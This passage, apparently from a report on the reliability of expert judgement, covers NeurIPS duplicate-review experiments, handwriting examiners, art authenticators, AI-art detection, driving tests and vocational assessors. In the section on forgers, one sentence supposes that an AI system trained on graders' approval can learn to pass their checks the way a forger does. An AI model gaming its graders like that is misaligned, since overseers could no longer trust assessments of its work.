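A better test would give both juries the same item and rules, and draw their members from the same pool. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice with research papers. At least three reviewers usually score each paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends whether to accept the paper. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions.

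Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 conference, describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Authors wrote a separate reply to each committee, and 166 papers completed the process.

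Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as organisers of NeurIPS in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. Their analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), covers 882 papers. Unlike in 2014, the area chairs did not know which papers had a second committee.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
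| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Papers turned down that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The chance figures and kappas follow from the committees' acceptance rates. In both years, the committees disagreed on about two thirds as many papers as they would have if they had chosen at random.

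Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had predicted 25% split decisions and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was about 30%. The actual figure, 25.9%, was within the range of these predictions. Researchers were shocked, however, when the same result was expressed as the share of accepted papers that a new committee would have replaced, which was about half. That share is much less certain than the 25.9% because it rests on only about 40 acceptances per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence put its plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment was much larger and gave almost the same result, with no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary.

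The 2021 split rate may be slightly too high or too low. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. These count as agreements, although neither committee finished judging them. Excluding them raises the split rate to 26.6% (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*). But some authors put much more effort into replying to the committee that already liked their paper, which may have made the committees disagree more often.

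Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might go up or down a grade, and if these near misses count as agreement, only 16% of decisions were inconsistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the split. In 48% of responses the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Chairs responded for fewer than half of the split papers, so these percentages may not be typical.

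Some disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. An author of one of these papers who saw only one committee's reviews would have had no hint that the decision was in doubt.

### How much single reviewers agree

The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence explained this with a model that divides the variance of reviewers' scores into three parts: 1.28 for reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality, 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness, and 1.27 for each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The last two correspond to level noise and pattern noise, and pattern noise was about five times as large. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, as NeurIPS did, therefore removes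 only a small part of the noise.

With harshness removed, half of the remaining variance is personal opinion, so the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 between two single reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence say that this fits the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but the committee scores are averages over at least three reviewers and should have correlated at about 0.75. With three reviewers per committee, a correlation of 0.55 between committees corresponds to only 0.29 between single reviewers. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 to 0.32, depending on the number of reviewers. That range is slightly below Ashton's average for wine judges.

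The model probably went wrong because reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and discuss the paper. When this brings their scores closer together, the model attributes the added agreement to the paper itself, although a separate committee would not share that agreement.

The 2021 scores support this explanation. Discussion barely brought the two committees closer, with the correlation between their average scores going from 0.575 before it to 0.586 afterwards. Within a committee, discussion can increase agreement much more. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that at ICLR, a similar conference, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the 2025 process. Agreement among panel members who have already talked is therefore poor evidence of what another panel would decide.

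### Estimates since 2021

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026. Huang wrote in October 2026 that only the two NeurIPS experiments had directly measured whether separate committees agree, and a month later *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) still began its case for redesigning peer review with them. For newer estimates, researchers fit a model to public review scores and use it to simulate a second committee.

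Huang estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. For NeurIPS 2021, the same method gives 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision, so the method somewhat overestimates consistency. Adding randomness to the chairs' decisions in the method removes most of the difference.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's first round, before any discussion. New reviewers repeating it in 2023 would have chosen 56% of the papers that the original reviewers chose. By 2027 this had fallen to 47%, compared with 32% for a random choice. Huang found no clear trend in instability, but used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend when they used those.

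The early part of the decline came from smaller differences between papers for reviewers to detect. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers received clearly high ratings and more clustered around the acceptance line. The variance among reviews of the same paper also fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so the decline did not come from more careless reviewing.

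Most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 came from a fall in reviews per paper, from nearly four to about three, and a change from six possible ratings to four. The conference had more than doubled in size, to 40,458 papers. In the simulation, these two changes to reviewing had a much larger effect than the small rise in noise, partly because a fifth of the papers tied exactly at the acceptance line.

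### Do juries agree better about poor work?

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that NeurIPS reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The table seems to support this, since a second committee would overturn about half of the acceptances but fewer than a fifth of the rejections.

However, this contrast would appear even if reviewers were equally good at judging both. Committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would overturn 75% of each other's acceptances but only 25% of their rejections. The real committees improved on both figures by the same proportion. This was unavoidable, because every split decision is one committee's acceptance and the other's rejection. For the same reason, the rarer verdict is always overturned at a higher rate. If a company's panels passed 90% of AI-written memos and had the same kappa as the NeurIPS committees, a second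 panel would overturn 59% of the rejections but only 7% of the acceptances.

Agreement on the very best papers is a better test. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the 882 papers and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced about one shared paper. If the committees' scores followed bell curves and correlated at 0.59, we would expect about seven. The shortfall from seven could be luck, but chairs also choose these papers for their broad interest, which may be even harder to agree on than quality.

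When one committee chose a paper for an honour, the other rejected it in 26 of 54 cases (48%), almost the same rate as for ordinary acceptances (51%). The other committee accepted all six papers chosen for full talks, but chose none of them for one.

There is less evidence that reviewers agree especially well about weak papers. Huang tested this indirectly with papers withdrawn from ICLR, which scored about one standard deviation lower than the rest. Reviewers' scores for these papers varied about as much as for other papers, with a standard deviation between 92% and 103% of the usual one. Reviewers may have discussed the withdrawn papers less and so had less chance to converge, which could hide slightly better initial agreement. Wine judges at the State Fair were more consistent about wines they disliked, but few research papers have faults as obvious as a spoiled wine's.

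Cortes and Lawrence based their conclusion largely on citations. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between the quality scores of the 414 accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The difference is only weak evidence that reviewers are better at judging poor papers than good ones, because citations are a flawed measure of quality and the accepted papers were selected largely on their scores, which narrows the range of those scores. Individual mistakes could still be large, as the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

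## Tests with known answers: how often authenticators are right

In a known-answer test, the organisers can mark each verdict right or wrong. That isn't possible when two NeurIPS committees disagree about a paper, because nobody can be sure which committee is right.

Tests with known answers also let researchers count false acceptances (passing something that isn't genuine) separately from false rejections (turning away something that is). A single accuracy figure hides the difference. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists looked at 150 MRI images, half of them real and half synthetic, and were right about half the time. They called roughly four in five images real, whether the images were real or synthetic, so they made few false rejections and many false acceptances. They also agreed closely,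 with an ICC of 0.85, so a hospital that measured only their agreement would have judged them reliable.

### Handwriting examiners

The most thorough test of authenticators comes from forensic handwriting examination. Examiners compare a document by an unknown writer with samples from a known person, and often testify in court about whether the same person wrote both. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) tested 86 practising examiners, half of whom had at least 16 years of experience. The FBI Laboratory funded the study and employed several of its authors.

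The organisers assigned each examiner 100 comparisons over about ten months, using scanned images. Most of the questioned documents were about half a page long, and the examiner could compare each with up to five samples from the known writer. In 44 of the comparisons, the same person had written the questioned document and the samples, but the examiners did not know this proportion. For the other 56, the organisers chose writers whose handwriting would look similar to a layperson, including some pairs of twins. Ten comparisons were repeats, which the examiners were not told.

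Examiners chose one of five conclusions each time. The table leaves out their second verdicts on the duplicates.

| Conclusion | Same writer (2,863 verdicts) | Different writers (3,713 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
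| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Examiners wrongly gave a definite match in 3.1% of verdicts on samples from different writers, and wrongly gave a definite non-match in 1.1% of verdicts on samples from the same writer. Including "probably" verdicts, the error rates were 7.9% and 3.2%. Examiners were much more willing to identify a writer than to rule one out, which makes sense because one person's handwriting varies and a few pages may not show its full range.

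Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that 3.1% is too low. Leaving out "no conclusion" verdicts raises it to 3.6%. Also counting "probably written" as an error, because jurors may treat it much like a definite verdict, raises it to 8.2% by Kukucka's calculation. Hicklin and colleagues, in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), corrected that last figure to 9.3%, which matches the table (7.9 / 85.3), but they denied that any single number is the error rate and disputed the claim about jurors.

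The right figure depends on how the verdict will be used. If a court or company would act on "probably", 9.3% is the better guide to how often a verdict on a pair by different writers would mislead it. If it would act only on definite verdicts, the figure is 3.1%.

A verdict of "no conclusion" is also some evidence that the writers were different. Examiners chose it more often when they were, so if half the pairs had different writers, 63% of the "no conclusion" verdicts would be on those pairs. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency among firearms examiners and argued that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

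Of the examiners' "written" verdicts, 93.1% were correct, but that figure depends heavily on how often the known person was the writer. If that were true in only 100 of 1,000 comparisons, equally skilled examiners, with the same rates as in the table, would say "written" correctly 54 times and wrongly 28 times. Only 66% of their "written" verdicts would then be correct.

### Hard pairs and shared mistakes

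Nearly half of the examiners made at least one definite false acceptance, but eight of them made 61 of the 114. The mistakes also clustered on certain pairs. The rate was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for other writers.

One pair of twins misled most of the examiners who compared their writing. Of 48 examiners, 13 said "written" and 19 said "probably written", while 11 leaned towards the right answer. Counting the duplicates, examiners wrongly gave the definite verdict of "written" 23 times, and in 19 of those cases they rated the comparison easy or very easy. Asking more examiners would not have helped, because the most common verdict pointed to the wrong answer. This did not happen with any of the other 179 sets of documents.

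On the blind duplicates, examiners gave the same verdict 68% of the time and came within one step of it 92% of the time. They reversed a definite verdict in 1% of cases. Of the 47 examiners who completed all ten duplicates, only one repeated every verdict, which is about the number expected if each verdict had a 68% chance of being repeated.

Different examiners gave the same verdict on a pair 40.4% of the time and came within one step of each other 84.5% of the time. If they had drawn verdicts at random from the overall mix, those figures would have been about 22% and 51%. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.24 for exact agreement, but about 0.68 if neighbouring verdicts count as agreement. Examiners mostly disagreed about how confident to be. In only 1.2% of comparisons did one say "written" and the other "not written".

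A second examiner would catch most definite false acceptances, because other examiners repeated only 7.9% of them. Two examiners working separately would both say "written" for about 1 in 400 pairs by different writers (3.1% × 7.9%). If their mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be about 1 in 1,000. This check requires that the second examiner not know the first one's verdict, and Kukucka points out that laboratories rarely check every case this way.

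Examiners were more likely to repeat their own mistakes. They made 20 definite false acceptances on pairs that they were later shown again, and they repeated eight of those errors. Seven of the eight involved twins, which suggests that the resemblance misled the examiners in the same way both times.

### Training and caution

Hicklin and colleagues divided the examiners into two groups by training. Sixty-three had at least two years of supervised training and had not testified before finishing it. The other 23 had less training, had taught themselves or had testified early.

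| | More training | Less training |
|---|---|---|
| Definite verdicts | 35% | 60% |
| "Written" verdicts that were correct | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| "Not written" verdicts that were correct | 99.0% | 95.2% |

The better-trained examiners were right more often when they gave a definite verdict, but they gave far fewer definite verdicts. The other examiners gave more wrong definite verdicts and also more correct ones. Caution alone could produce this pattern, because examiners who give definite verdicts only on the clearest pairs will be right more often even if they are no better at comparing them. The training was also not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Experience, education and how often examiners did this work had no detectable relationship with performance.

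Two examiners answered "no conclusion" in more than half of their comparisons, which kept their error rates down but would make them of little use to a court.

### Are professionals better than laypeople?

An error rate is more informative when we know how untrained people do on the same test. In *Writer identification by professional document examiners*, Kam, Fielding and Conn (1997) gave more than 100 professionals 144 pairs of documents each and compared their results with those of laypeople of similar education. The professionals wrongly matched 6.5% of the documents, compared with 38.3% for the laypeople.

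Both groups made correct matches at about the same rate, according to a summary in *United States v. Hidalgo* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2002). The professionals' advantage was therefore in noticing when two similar handwriting samples came from different people. A test made up only of true matches would not have shown this advantage.

The professionals' 6.5% is about twice the 3.1% in the later study, but Kam and his co-authors also counted verdicts of "strong probability" as matches. Their figure is therefore more comparable to the later study's 7.9%, which includes verdicts of "probably written". The studies also used different documents, so they don't show whether examiners have improved.

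Examiners should also know how common a feature is, because sharing a rare feature is stronger evidence that two documents have the same writer. Just before the release of a US government-funded database on how common different features are, researchers asked 18 handwriting specialists who wrote reports for investigations and courts, and 77 novices, to estimate what percentage of American adults had each of 60 features in their writing. The specialists' estimates were off by an average of 21 percentage points and the novices' by 26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by about 25.

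Averaging the specialists' estimates reduced the error from 20.4 points for a typical specialist to 16.8, and taking the median reduced it to 16.1. Averaging 17 specialists should have cancelled out most of their individual noise, so much of the remaining error was probably shared bias. People tended to overestimate the frequency of very rare features and underestimate that of very common ones. A statistical model that corrected for this, and gave more weight to the more precise judges, reduced the error to 14.9 points, which is still large for evidence in a criminal trial.

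### Testing art experts

Blind tests of art experts have a long history but have produced few numbers. According to Ideas Roadshow's *The Knowing Eye*, Charles I had the labels taken off a shipment of paintings to see whether his architect, Inigo Jones, could name the artists. Narrow specialisation makes a modern version harder to run. *Revealing Rembrandt*, a paper on how viewers respond to art, notes that one expert may know a period's history and another its painting methods, which makes it hard to assemble a group with the same expertise.

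Another obstacle is that the answer key can itself depend on expert judgment. In CODART's *Authentication by the Crowd* (2016), the psychologists Fenna Poletiek and Kerwin Olfers describe a test in which 23 young adults with no background in art saw 50 landscapes by the Dutch painter Jan van Goyen, then judged which of 50 more were by him. They were right 56.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. But their answers were scored against a catalogue compiled by art historians, so if the catalogue was wrong about a painting, a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

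Museum staff have sometimes tested experts with copies they made themselves. TIME reported that guests at a dinner for supporters of Harvard's Fogg Museum had to pick a real Picasso drawing from three. The museum had made the other two by touching up printed copies with charcoal, and had put one of them in the original's frame. The chairman of Princeton's art department and the Fogg's own secretary both chose wrongly. James Rorimer, who then ran the Metropolitan Museum of Art, declined to take part, saying that people shouldn't give offhand opinions about authenticity at a dinner party. His objection was reasonable, because experts normally have time, good light and documents.

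TIME reported that 1,827 visitors to a postwar exhibition of fakes in Amsterdam, some of them experts, filled out a questionnaire, and only seven identified every picture correctly. This result can't be interpreted without knowing how many pictures there were. Tossing a coin for each picture would have produced about seven perfect scores if there were eight pictures, but almost certainly none if there were 20.

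*The conundrum of modern art* (Verpooten and Dewitte, 2017) reports an experiment that did not involve forgeries, in which 106 artists and other art professionals and 87 laypeople rated portrait photographs of women. Some photographs came from the collection of the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York, and others were plain portraits from a study of facial attractiveness. The professionals rated a plain portrait higher when it carried a MoMA mark, but the laypeople did not.

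Verpooten said in an interview with Dolan (2017), *Scientist explains prestige-biased learning*, that the professionals were also no better than laypeople at telling which photographs were museum works. Artnet News' *Art Experts Easily Tricked by Prestige, Study Claims* reports that the professionals even called MoMA's works fake more often than the plain portraits. It also quotes a critic who objected that the experiment did not measure skill at detecting fakes. The objection seems right, because nobody had imitated a particular artist. Participants had no known style to check the photographs against and had to guess which ones a museum would collect.

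The effect of the label is more informative, and resembles the effect of false origin labels on the wine judges in Ashton's experiment. Trusting the label is reasonable in itself, since MoMA's curators choose carefully. But when a buyer asks for a second opinion on a museum's judgement, an expert who is swayed by the museum's name partly repeats that judgement.

### Telling human art from AI art

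AI-generated images have made controlled tests easier, because researchers can generate the fakes and get the genuine works directly from the artists. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues collected 280 works from 53 artists and generated 350 images in the same styles with five AI systems. Each participant judged 20 images from a pool that also contained some edited ones. The figures below cover only the unedited images and exclude "not sure" answers.

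| | Correct | AI images accepted as human | Human works rejected as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 members of the public | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 25% | 24% |
| 13 artists experienced at spotting AI images | 83% | 15% | 21% |

Art training reduced both kinds of mistake, while experience at spotting AI images mainly reduced false acceptances. The 13 experts looked for small inconsistencies, which human artists also make. In one human painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and experts took this as a sign of AI. With so few experts, the gap between 15% and 21% could easily be due to chance.

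The experts may also have become used to particular AI systems. They caught only 65% of images from Adobe's Firefly, then the newest of the major systems, while the larger group of professionals caught 75%. The experts' figure comes from very few images, but familiarity with older systems is a plausible explanation. All five systems are now old.

More recently, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who considered themselves art experts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for people with no familiarity with art. The experts' score is well below the 75% for professional artists in 2024, but the pictures and participants were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the task has become harder. Respondents also tended to think that their favorite picture was made by a human. People who knew more about human art were more accurate, but this tendency was no weaker among them,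 so experts may also be biased toward thinking that a human made an AI image they admire.

### What attribution histories show

Most of what people know about art experts' mistakes comes from individual cases. The best-known long-running case is the changing list of paintings attributed to Rembrandt. In the 1930s the standard catalogue contained more than 600. The Rembrandt Research Project, a team of Dutch art historians, began re-examining them in 1968 and rejected a large share. In 2014 its leader, Ernst van de Wetering, returned about 70 to the list, bringing the total to roughly 340.

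When experts accept a painting, reject it and then accept it again, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the reversals alone, because the latest catalogue is also an expert opinion. Some objects never get a settled answer. Gao records in *Determining Authenticity & Detecting Forgeries* that the Getty Museum's marble kouros, a statue of a young man, has been labelled as Greek from about 530 BC "or modern forgery".

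World-famous authorities certified seven of Han van Meegeren's forgeries as Vermeers, according to TIME, and he earned $2.8 million from forgery. He confessed in 1945, when he faced punishment for selling a supposed national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. Chemical analysis later found Bakelite, an early plastic, in his paintings, according to the lecture notes *Can You Spot a Fake*.

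From the 1990s until the late 2000s, the Knoedler gallery in New York sold dozens of supposedly undiscovered works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and their contemporaries. A painter in Queens had made them. Some specialists reacted favourably to the works, but in 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research declined to accept one of the supposed Pollocks.

False rejections also happen, though they attract less attention. In 2015 a New Jersey auction house estimated the value of a small painting at $700. Bidders suspected it was valuable, and a Paris dealer bought it for about a million dollars, then resold it as a lost Rembrandt, according to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Art Authentication by the Crowd*.

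Specialists can fairly reply that such cases are unusual. Jane Kallir, who compiled the catalogue of Egon Schiele's works, receives more than 100 submissions a year, about 95% of which are not by Schiele. In Kallir (2026), *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, she writes that she and her staff can easily identify most of these without special equipment.

This is believable, but the fakes that matter most are the few good ones. Suppose an authenticator received 100 works, five of them genuine, and gave definite acceptances at the same rates as the handwriting examiners. The authenticator would accept about 2.7 genuine works and 2.9 fakes, so more than half of the accepted works would be fake. Kallir probably does much better because most of the fakes are so poor. Her office's records can't confirm this, though, since any fake she had accepted would be listed as a genuine Schiele.

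For the same reason, nobody can calculate an error rate from attribution histories. That would require knowing how many works experts judged and how many they got wrong. Nobody has counted all the routine verdicts, most of which may have been correct, and successful forgeries are still accepted as genuine. The British forger Eric Hebborn claimed that experts had found only a fraction of the hundreds of drawings he sold, according to The Courtauld's *Art and Artifice* (2023). Forgers have reason to boast, so he may have exaggerated, but nobody can check.

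### When someone is trying to deceive the expert

Forgery differs from noise because the forger can study what experts look for. Experts rely on signs that usually go with genuine work, such as old paper or a typical brushstroke. Once a forger can reproduce those signs, experts can no longer use them to tell genuine works from fakes. Hebborn mixed his own inks and bought antique paper to pass technical tests. Van Meegeren painted the kind of religious scenes that scholars already suspected Vermeer had made early in his career, so his forgeries seemed to confirm their theory.

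This kind of deception gives all experts who rely on the same signs the same bias. A second opinion helps only if it depends on something the forger overlooked, as the chemical tests for Bakelite did.

Forgers can also choose what to fake. According to The Conversation, twentieth-century Russian art attracts them because its materials resemble those on sale today, many documents have disappeared and there are few specialists. Forgers also benefit from inconsistency between experts if they can approach several and show buyers only the favourable opinion. If each expert has a 3.1% chance of a definite false acceptance, and their errors are independent, a forger who approaches ten has a 27% chance of getting at least one such acceptance.

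The error rates from the handwriting study don't cover this situation, because the organisers did not ask anyone to disguise their writing. *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001) comes closer, since its test included simulated signatures. According to the US District Court for the District of Arizona, examiners in a signature study had a false acceptance rate of 0.5%. But a test like this measures only how well examiners detect simulations by the people who took part, and a professional forger might fool them more often.

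In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers paid readers who were expert at spotting AI text $45 each to list the clues they used. They turned the lists into a guidebook and instructed OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. Many automatic detectors did much worse on these articles, but the readers as a group were not fooled.

The model may have followed the guidebook badly, in which case a newer model might succeed. Or the readers may have noticed things they could not put into words. Poletiek and Olfers suggest that art experts do this too, often knowing at once that a painting is not authentic but struggling to say why.

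Human experts may also rely on different signs than software does. In the study by Ha and colleagues, the best automatic detector mistook 3% of ordinary AI images for human work. This rose to 21% after the researchers treated the images with Glaze, a program that subtly changes an image to disguise its style from AI systems. The 13 experts mistook only 9% of the treated images for human work.

A forger who can submit many attempts and see which ones pass can learn what works without knowing which clues the expert uses. An AI system can learn in much the same way when its developers train it on graders' approval.

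## Re-examination studies: how consistently assessors certify tradespeople

Wine judges and authenticators rely mainly on experience, but trade assessors also have a written list of what the candidate must be able to do. If written standards make judgement more reliable, assessors who certify electricians, hairdressers and drivers should agree with each other more than wine judges do.

### How an assessor decides

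In England, many people working in a trade have proved their competence through National Vocational Qualifications (NVQs). *On the reliability of results in vocational assessment* (Harth and Hemker, 2011), written for Ofqual, the exams regulator, describes the procedure. An assessor watched the candidate do ordinary jobs at work, asked questions, and could also accept photographs, written accounts or a manager's statement. The candidate collected the records in a portfolio. The assessor judged the candidate "competent" or "not yet competent" on each requirement, and candidates had to meet them all, so strength in one area could not make up for weakness in another. An internal verifier at the same college or firm then checked a sample of the assessor's decisions, and an external verifier from the organisation awarding the certificate sampled the work of both.

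The lists were very detailed. For a beginners' unit on plaiting hair, the assessor had to watch the candidate at least three times and see five cornrows, a French plait, and twists covering a quarter of the head. But the candidate also had to keep "a suitable and even tension", and the assessor had to decide what was suitable. Greatorex and Shannon (2003), in *How can NVQ assessors' judgements be standardised?*, interviewed assessors of shop workers at two colleges and found that the assessors interpreted even "observed on three occasions" in different ways.

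A whole NVQ typically involved more than a thousand separate judgements. If an assessor got each of 1,000 judgements right 99.9% of the time, a fully competent candidate would still have a 63% chance of wrongly failing at least one. Greatorex and Shannon, citing earlier research by Alison Wolf, report that in practice assessors formed an overall view of the candidate and did not add up separate decisions. The separate judgements therefore affected the final verdict less than their number suggests.

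### Retests and re-marks

Researchers can check an assessor's verdict with a retest or a re-mark. In a retest, the candidate performs again for a second assessor. In a re-mark, several assessors judge the same portfolio, recording or piece of work. If the verdicts differ in a retest, the candidate may have had a bad day, one task may have been harder, or the assessors may have different standards. A re-mark rules out the first two explanations.

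The same distinction applies to AI work. If a company has an AI system write a second memo about the same contract and gives that memo to a second lawyer, it is running a retest, and the two memos may differ in quality. To measure the noise in its lawyers' judgement, the company has to give them the same memo.

Re-marking a portfolio is somewhat artificial, because the assessors can't question the candidate as they normally would. Two assessors can instead watch the same performance, but then they may influence each other. In the 1990s Michael Eraut's team watched assessments at six sites and found that assessors from the same centre generally agreed, but suspected that the assessors did not feel free to disagree in front of researchers.

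### Driving tests

The British driving test works in a similar way to tests for tradespeople, and researchers have studied it with both designs. An examiner fails anyone who commits one serious or dangerous fault, or more than 15 lesser ones. *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) reports on 366 volunteers who took a second test within a few days of the first. Neither the candidates nor the second examiners knew the first result. This appears to be the retest that *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (Baughan and Simpson, 1999) describes as taking place at 20 test centres in late 1998.

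| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 |

Only 64% of the candidates got the same result both times, compared with the 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.25. Of those who passed the first test, 42% failed the second.

Baughan and Sexton think the examiners had little to do with this. They argue that many learners book the test too early, when even their best driving would barely earn a pass. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a candidate makes serious faults at random, at a steady average rate, and a single one means failure. If the average is *m* serious faults per test, the chance of passing is *p* = e^(−*m*), and the chance of getting the same result on two tests is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

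| Average serious faults per test | Chance of passing | Chance of the same result twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% |

The examiner in this model never makes a mistake, but candidates near the borderline still get inconsistent results. Results are least consistent for someone who averages about 0.7 serious faults and so passes half the time. Noise in the assessor's judgement has a similar effect. An assessor who is slightly harsh or lenient will still pass excellent work and fail terrible work, but can reach a different verdict on work close to the standard.

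The retest results suggest that many candidates were borderline. If each candidate had a fixed chance of passing, the counts in the first table imply that these chances averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. A typical candidate's chance of passing was therefore between 16% and 64%.

Candidates who fail can also retake the test, which those who pass by luck don't have to do. In the model, someone who averages one serious fault per test has a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Baughan and Sexton reply that the test's main purpose is to make learners practise enough before they drive alone. A noisy test can still do this if it reliably fails people who are far below the standard.

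Two examiners have to judge the same drive to separate the examiners' inconsistency from the candidates'. Baughan and Sexton say that British checks of this kind show very high agreement, but they give no figure. *Licence to drive* (2019), a Swedish thesis, reports on 535 tests in which one of five supervising examiners rode along with the regular examiner, and the two gave the same verdict in 93%. The kappa would be about 0.85 if 40% of candidates passed, as in the British retest, and 0.61 if 90% passed.

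Some of the Swedish disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, but the examiners most often suggested that they disagreed because one sat in the front and the other in the back. Better seating might therefore have raised agreement above 93%. But the regular examiners knew a supervisor was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Two examiners in the same car disagreed about 7% of the Swedish drives, while 36% of the British candidates got different results on two drives. The tests and countries differ, but a gap this large supports the view that candidates' driving varies more than examiners' judgement does. Part of the gap may come from the examiner's other choices, such as the route, which is the same for two examiners in one car but could differ between two drives.

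The thesis also covers the Swedish theory test, which has 65 multiple-choice questions and an answer key. It estimates that about 80% of candidates would get the same result on an equivalent version, and that 13% get the wrong result. The average score was very close to the pass mark, so many candidates were borderline. School exams have the same problem with candidates near grade boundaries. *A review of research into the reliability of examinations* (Wilmut and colleagues, 1996) cites a simulation in which marks with a reliability of 0.90 were divided into seven grades, and about a quarter of candidates got the wrong grade.

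New drivers' accidents give some evidence about whether examiners record the right things. Baughan and Sexton compared the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents they reported in their first six months. Men who had passed with many minor faults had no more accidents than other men, and faults and accidents were only weakly related among women. But drivers with many faults also drove less, especially at night. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, Baughan and Sexton found that drivers with more faults had more accidents. All these drivers had passed, so the comparison does not show how well the test separates safe drivers from unsafe ones.

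### Re-marked portfolios

Roger Murphy and colleagues carried out the first large re-mark of NVQ work in 1995. They asked assessors in bricklaying, vehicle maintenance, care, business administration and supervisory management to judge units from candidates' portfolios. According to Greatorex and Shannon, between three and seven assessors judged each of 35 units, and for 16 of them at least one assessor said "competent" and another said "not yet competent".

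*Reliability issues in competence-based assessment* (Harth and van Rijn, 2010) describes the same research as finding good agreement on portfolios. The two accounts are compatible because a single dissenter among several assessors can split a unit. If five assessors judged each unit and each was equally likely to dissent, splits on 16 of 35 units would mean that any two assessors agreed about 80% of the time. The figure would be about 70% with three assessors per unit and about 85% with seven.

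As with the lawyers' memos, whether 80% agreement is good depends on how many candidates pass. If two assessors each pass 90 of the same 100 candidates, they will agree on 80 even if they never fail the same person. The table shows three possible levels of agreement.

| Agreement | Both pass | Disagree | Both fail | Kappa | Share of one assessor's failures that the other would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
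| 82% | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 90% | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 96% | 88 | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 20% |

Two assessors can agree on 90% of candidates even though half of the people one of them fails would have passed with the other. This happens when each assessor fails 10% of candidates. At that failure rate, they would agree on about 82% of candidates if each chose whom to fail at random.

The assessors in Greatorex and Shannon's own re-mark did no better than that, although nearly all their verdicts were refusals. Ten assessors from the two colleges judged 16 portfolios for a unit on giving customers information and advice. They gave 156 verdicts, of which 15 were "competent", 121 "not yet competent" and 20 "insufficient evidence". If we count the last two as refusals, pairs of assessors agreed 82% of the time, but random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed 83% of the time.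 The 15 "competent" verdicts were spread over 11 portfolios, and no portfolio received more than two.

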